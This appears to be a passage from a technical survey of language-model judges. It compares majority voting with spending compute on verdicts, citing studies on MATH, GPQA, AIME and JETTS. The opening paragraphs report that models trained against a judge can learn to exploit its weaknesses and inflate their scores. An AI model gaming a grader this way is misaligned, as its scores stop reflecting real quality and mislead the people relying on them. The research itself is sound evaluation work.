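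A judge's agreement with GPT-OSS-120B before training didn't predict how GPT-OSS-120B would rate the models trained with that judge. A 14B judge that didn't reason but had a written rubric for each request agreed with GPT-OSS-120B slightly more than the 8B reasoning judge did (89.7 against 89.3). Yet GPT-OSS-120B's ratings fell for models trained with the rubric judge and rose for those trained with the 8B reasoning judge.

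Reasoning alone wasn't enough either. Liu and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train two more judges to reason, without showing them GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning. Their agreement was 85.1 and 86.0, close to the 85.9 of the 4B judge that had learned from that reasoning. But models trained with these two judges scored poorly when GPT-OSS-120B graded them, much like models trained with judges that don't reason. One explanation is that a judge that learns from GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning also picks up its weaknesses, so a model that learns to exploit them gets higher scores from GPT-OSS-120B too.

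GPT-OSS-120B's ratings fell most for models trained with the low-effort judge. Models trained with the medium-effort judge did better, but on average neither group matched the models trained with the high-effort judge. More thinking made the judge a better substitute for GPT-OSS-120B, but the experiment doesn't show that it led to answers people would prefer.

Tests with answer keys give a more encouraging result. *Reward Reasoning Model* uses its 32B judge to train a 7B model on questions without showing either model the answers. The 7B model's accuracy rose steadily on MMLU-Pro and GPQA, where persuasive text earns no credit. The same paper also uses its judges to label 80,000 fixed pairs of answers for training Qwen2.5-7B. The trained model scored 55.4 on an earlier version of Arena-Hard with the 32B judge's labels and 51.9 with GPT-4o's, but the confidence intervals overlap and another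 language model did the scoring. A model trained on fixed pairs also has much less opportunity to find a judge's weaknesses than one that produces new answers and receives a score for each.

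## Spending a fixed budget on solving or on judging

A person running a language model on a hard problem can use extra compute to write more answers or to check the ones already written. The most direct way to compare the two is to fix the total compute and measure which finds the right answer more often.

Majority voting, also called self-consistency, selects an answer without a judge. The solver answers the same problem many times, a program extracts the final answers, and the most common one is chosen. Voting takes almost no compute beyond generating the answers. A judge is therefore worth using only if it chooses better than a vote would if the judge's compute were used to generate more answers.

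### What a budget buys

Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, put both uses on one scale. A model with $P$ parameters performs about $2P$ operations for each token it writes. If it writes $S$ answers and $V$ verdicts on each, and a verdict is $r$ times as long as an answer, the total compute is proportional to

$$C = S(1 + rV)$$

One unit is the compute needed to write one answer. With $r = 1$, 64 unchecked answers take 64 units, and so do 8 answers with 7 verdicts each, since 8 × (1 + 7) = 64. The formula leaves out the compute needed to read the problem and the answer, so it somewhat understates how much judging uses.

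Whether it is better to vote over many answers or to judge a few depends on the problem. Suppose the solver gets a problem right 40% of the time, gives one particular wrong answer 20% of the time, and otherwise gives a variety of wrong answers. A vote over 64 answers picks the right one about 98% of the time. A perfect judge choosing among 8 answers also succeeds about 98% of the time, because at least one of the 8 is right that often. If the solver is instead right 20% of the time and repeats the same mistake 40% of the time, the vote succeeds about 2% of the time and the perfect judge 83%.

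So a judge is worth the compute mainly on problems where the solver's most common answer is wrong, and only if the judge doesn't also mistake that answer for the right one. Such problems can be common. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) tested two small models on GPQA Diamond, the hardest part of GPQA. Voting made a right answer less likely on 65.7% of the problems when Llama-3-8B was the solver, and on 56.6% when Qwen2.5-7B was. GPQA is multiple choice, so wrong answers can spread across only a few options.

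### When written verdicts overtake voting

Earlier studies had compared voting and judging at the same number of answers. On that basis, a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B judge that wrote 32 verdicts per answer looked efficient, because it matched voting with a quarter as many answers. But its verdicts could be twice as long as an answer. At that length, generating and judging an answer took 1 + 2 × 32 = 65 times as much compute as generating it alone, so the judge needed about 16 times as much compute as voting to match it.

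Singhi and colleagues then compared many splits of the budget, with up to 256 answers and 32 verdicts on each answer. The same model solved and judged, although the two smaller judges had extra training on verdicts that GPT-4o wrote while it could see the correct solution. The table shows how much compute judging needed relative to voting.

| Solver and judge | Test | To match voting | For the largest reported gain | Gain over voting |
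|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned judge | MATH | 8× | 128× | 3.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned judge | AIME 2024 | 16× | 256× | almost double |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, fine-tuned judge | MATH | 64× | 512× | 5.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, prompted judge | MATH | 4× | 64× | 1.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, prompted judge | GPQA Diamond | – | 256× | 2.5% |
| QwQ-32B, prompted judge | AIME 2025 | 4× | 16× | 2.5% |

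For the 8B Llama model on MATH, voting stopped improving at around 128 answers. Eight times that compute is enough to generate about a thousand answers, and 128 times is close to the largest compute budget in the experiment. Judging overtakes voting at these budgets partly because generating more answers no longer improves the voting results.

The reasoning model QwQ-32B, which could write up to 32,768 tokens for each answer and each verdict, showed the same pattern as the other models, with a lower threshold than the small ones. Better judges may also overtake voting at a smaller budget, since on MATH the fine-tuned 8B judge needed up to 16 times less compute than the same model with only a prompt.

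The gains fit the idea that judges help when the most common answer is wrong. With 32 verdicts per answer, the 8B judge showed a relative improvement over voting of up to 30% on the hardest MATH problems, and a much smaller one on the easiest.

Many of the other gains are tiny. The MATH sample has 128 problems, so a gain of 1.7% is about two problems, and 2.5% of the 30 problems in AIME 2025 is less than one. The values of $r$ come from the token limits, not from the number of tokens the models wrote. If the verdicts were shorter relative to the answers than the limits imply, judging would overtake voting earlier than the table shows.

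### Splitting a larger budget

For each budget, Singhi and colleagues found the best number of answers and the best number of verdicts per answer, then fitted a power law to each. For the 8B Llama model, the results were

$$S \propto C^{0.57}, \qquad V \propto C^{0.39}$$

With ten times the budget, a solver should then produce about 3.7 times as many answers, with 2.5 times as many verdicts on each. The exponents for answers and verdicts were 0.75 and 0.32 for Qwen-2.5-7B, and 0.69 and 0.43 for Llama-3.3-70B. Singhi and colleagues conclude that the number of answers should grow faster than the number of verdicts on each.

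Most of the budget can still go to judging, because $V$ counts only the verdicts on each answer. The total number of verdicts is $SV$, which for the 8B model grows as $C^{0.96}$, faster than the number of answers. With 8 verdicts per answer and $r = 2$, judging already takes 16 of every 17 units. The exponents are rough. For the other two models they add up to more than 1, which can't hold indefinitely, because the verdicts would eventually use more than the whole budget.

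*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) tried these growth rates as a fixed rule in new settings. In one, Llama-3.1-70B wrote the answers, a language model picked at random from a set of eight gave each verdict, and a verdict used as much of the budget as an answer. The table shows how far each rule fell short of the best split in hindsight, averaged over budgets.

| Rule | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
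| One verdict per answer | 0.10 points | 2.58 points |
| Nine verdicts per answer | 1.69 points | 3.84 points |
| Growth rates adapted from Singhi and colleagues | 0.05 points | 1.20 points |

Extra verdicts were useless on MATH-500 and useful on GPQA, and a short formula explains why. Suppose the solver is right with probability $p$, and the judge accepts right answers with probability $t$ and wrong ones with probability $f$. If the system submits a random accepted answer, then however many answers it samples, its chance of being right can't exceed

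$$\frac{pt}{pt + (1-p)f}$$

On MATH-500, moving from one verdict to a majority of nine raised $t$ from 0.931 to 0.955 but also $f$ from 0.507 to 0.534. For a solver that is right half the time, the ceiling drops from 64.7% to 64.1%. A third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges, so a majority vote mostly confirmed the mistake. On GPQA, nine verdicts cut acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and raised acceptance of right ones by 7%.

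No fixed split did well in every setting Iyengar tried. A method that first measured the judges' errors on a small labelled sample came within 0.1 points of the best split on both of these tests. The value of another verdict seems to depend on which wrong answers are in the pool and whether they look convincing, neither of which can be inferred from the budget.

### Judges that write no reasoning

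A model that reads an answer once and outputs a score has an $r$ close to zero. *Budget-Aware Test-Time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (Montgomery, Tan and colleagues, 2025) compares a 1.5-billion-parameter model of this kind with Heimdall, a judge that writes out its reasoning. A 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model wrote the answers, and Heimdall is a version of that same model.

On AIME 2025, scoring 32 answers took 2% as much computation as writing them, while judging each answer once with Heimdall took about 155% as much. The gap was wider in running time. On a single processor, writing the answers took 1,434 seconds, scoring them took 1.7 seconds, and judging each one twice with Heimdall took 3,424 seconds.

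The scoring model was a poor judge by itself. Submitting the highest-scoring of 32 answers gave 60.8% accuracy, compared with 66.6% for majority voting. Combining the scores with the vote gave 69.1%. In the best combination, an answer that appears $n$ times among $N$ samples, with average score $\bar{q}$, gets

$$\bar{q} - 0.5\,\frac{\ln N}{n+1}$$

With 32 samples, the penalty is 0.87 for an answer that appears once and 0.11 for one that appears 15 times. A lone answer needs a much higher score to win, so the method is less likely to choose the occasional wrong answer that the scoring model rates highly. The same combination beat voting by 2.1 points on both AIME 2024 and GPQA, and by 0.8 points on LiveBench's mathematics. Its 2.5-point gain on AIME 2025 again amounts to less than one problem.

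At equal compute, this combination beat Heimdall at budgets up to about the compute needed to write 35 answers, even though Heimdall's verdicts were also combined with the vote. At larger budgets Heimdall won. Montgomery and colleagues highlight a lead of 15.3% over Heimdall at a time limit of 13.8 minutes, but the lead shrinks to 2.8% at 15.7 minutes. Judging by their timings, this is probably because there was time to write and judge only one answer with Heimdall at the first limit, but four at the second. The scoring model could choose among 16 answers at both limits, so the larger lead comes from comparing a choice among 16 answers with a single answer.

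### Whether benchmark scores predict better choices

If judges have to compete with voting, a user would like to know from a benchmark score which judge will choose well. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) built JETTS, a benchmark described in *Evaluating Judges as Evaluators*, to test this. Ten judges with 7 to 70 billion parameters chose among ten answers from the same solver, in mathematics, coding and instruction following. One of the ten was the solver's default answer, written by always taking the most likely next token. The score for a judge is

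$$h = \frac{\text{accuracy with the judge} - \text{accuracy of the default answer}}{\text{accuracy of a perfect choice} - \text{accuracy of the default answer}}$$

A judge that always finds the best answer gets 1, and one that adds nothing gets 0.

Scores on RewardBench broadly predicted scores on JETTS, but showed little of the difference between small and large judges. The 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Critic is only about 4% behind the 70-billion-parameter version on RewardBench. On JETTS, the smaller model captured 4% of the possible gain and the larger one 18%. RewardBench pairs answers from different models, so a judge can often use style to guess which is better. JETTS, like JudgeBench, removes most of these style cues.

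Even the large judges rarely beat a vote. On GSM8K, only two 70B judges did substantially better than the vote, and only for weaker solvers. On the hardest MATH problems, only one judge did. The code tasks had no vote for comparison, but most judges picked answers that were worse than the default one.

The comparison also favors the judges because it holds the number of answers fixed and ignores the compute used for judging. Most of the judges compared every pair, and ten answers make 45 pairs. If each comparison were as long as an answer, generating and judging ten answers would take as much compute as a vote over 55 answers. However, these judges predate the current reasoning models, and some write no explanation at all, so JETTS provides little evidence about what longer thinking would add.

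### Newer reasoning models

Tests from 2026 have not overturned the case for voting, although few of them hold compute fixed. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), a panel of three open models beat majority voting on every test that still had room for improvement. Both methods started from the same pool of answers, so the panel used more compute overall because it also had to judge them.

Gupta, Slivinski and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?*, did match the budgets. Their system, built from Qwen3-14B and GPT-OSS-20B, rewrites an answer as a chain of steps, has judges check each step, and either certifies the answer or declines to give one. It wrote about 45,000 tokens per problem, the equivalent of eight and a half ordinary answers. On 100 GPQA questions, they compared it with a vote over eight answers, which also declined to give an answer when too few agreed.

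Both methods answered 35% of the questions. The certified answers were right 87.6% of the time and the voted ones 82.9%, but the 95% interval for the difference runs from −8.2 to 18.5 points. A vote over 30 answers, which used 1.57 times as many tokens in total, answered 41% of the questions and got 92.7% of those right. The system also used part of its budget on work that was never judged. In a separate run, 52 of the 88 attempts that finished had failed while the system was still rewriting the answer into steps.

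Extra compute can also go into one longer answer. *Think Again or Think Longer?* (Dip, Zhou and Zhang, 2026) compared this with a second pass in which Qwen3-4B checks its first answer and may change it.

| MATH-500 | Accuracy | Tokens per problem |
|---|---|---|
| First answer, limit of 4,096 tokens | 59.0% | 4,313 |
| The same, then always check | 75.5% | 8,125 |
| The same, then check when a trained model expects it to help | 76.3% | 7,104 |
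| First answer, limit of 8,192 tokens | 76.0% | 5,124 |

A longer first attempt was as accurate as checking and used much less compute. But many of the short attempts failed because they hit the limit, so the second pass often finished the solution instead of judging it. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, the checks lowered accuracy from 76.5% to 72.3% because the model abandoned right answers more often than it corrected wrong ones. Voting over five answers raised accuracy from 76.5% to 78.4%, at about five times the tokens.

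These studies mostly vary how many verdicts a judge gives or how long the solver thinks, rather than how long the judge thinks. Montgomery and colleagues, for example, cut the solver's reasoning at limits from 0 to 16,384 tokens but did not vary the limit on Heimdall's. Eight answers with one verdict each also use 64 units of compute if $r = 7$, meaning each verdict is seven times as long as an answer. Comparing this setup with seven ordinary verdicts per answer, and with a vote over 64 answers, would show whether a judge should use its share of the budget to think longer or to judge more often.

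### Answers that cannot be matched

Voting needs a program that can tell when two answers are the same. This is easy for option letters but harder for mathematical expressions, which is why Gupta and colleagues compared the two methods only on GPQA. In JETTS, voting was impossible on one mathematics set because GPT-4o graded the full text of each answer without extracting a final result. Two correct programs or proofs can differ in every line, so there are usually no matching answers to count.

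For such tasks, how the judging budget is spent can affect the result. In *V1*, Singh, Li and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS and Qwen3 models choose among their own solutions to programming and mathematics problems. Comparing solutions in pairs consistently beat rating each one alone at the same total number of calls, counting both answers and verdicts. There are 120 possible pairs among 16 solutions, but the method typically used only 16 to 48 comparisons, mostly pairing solutions with similar records so far, as in a chess tournament.

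For proofs, *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports a similar advantage for OSVerify, a more structured procedure in which one component looks for possible errors and another decides whether they are real. The table gives the share of invalid proofs that GPT-OSS-120B caught while wrongly rejecting at most 5% of the valid ones.

| Method | Putnam problems | Hard2Verify | First Proof |
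|---|---|---|---|
| One verdict | 0% | 54.4% | 0% |
| Vote over 16 verdicts | 38.4% | 69.2% | 35.9% |
| OSVerify | 70.4% | 84.7% | 58.0% |

OSVerify beat voting over verdicts at every matched token budget. Once the component that confirms errors was trained, the same result took about a quarter of the compute.
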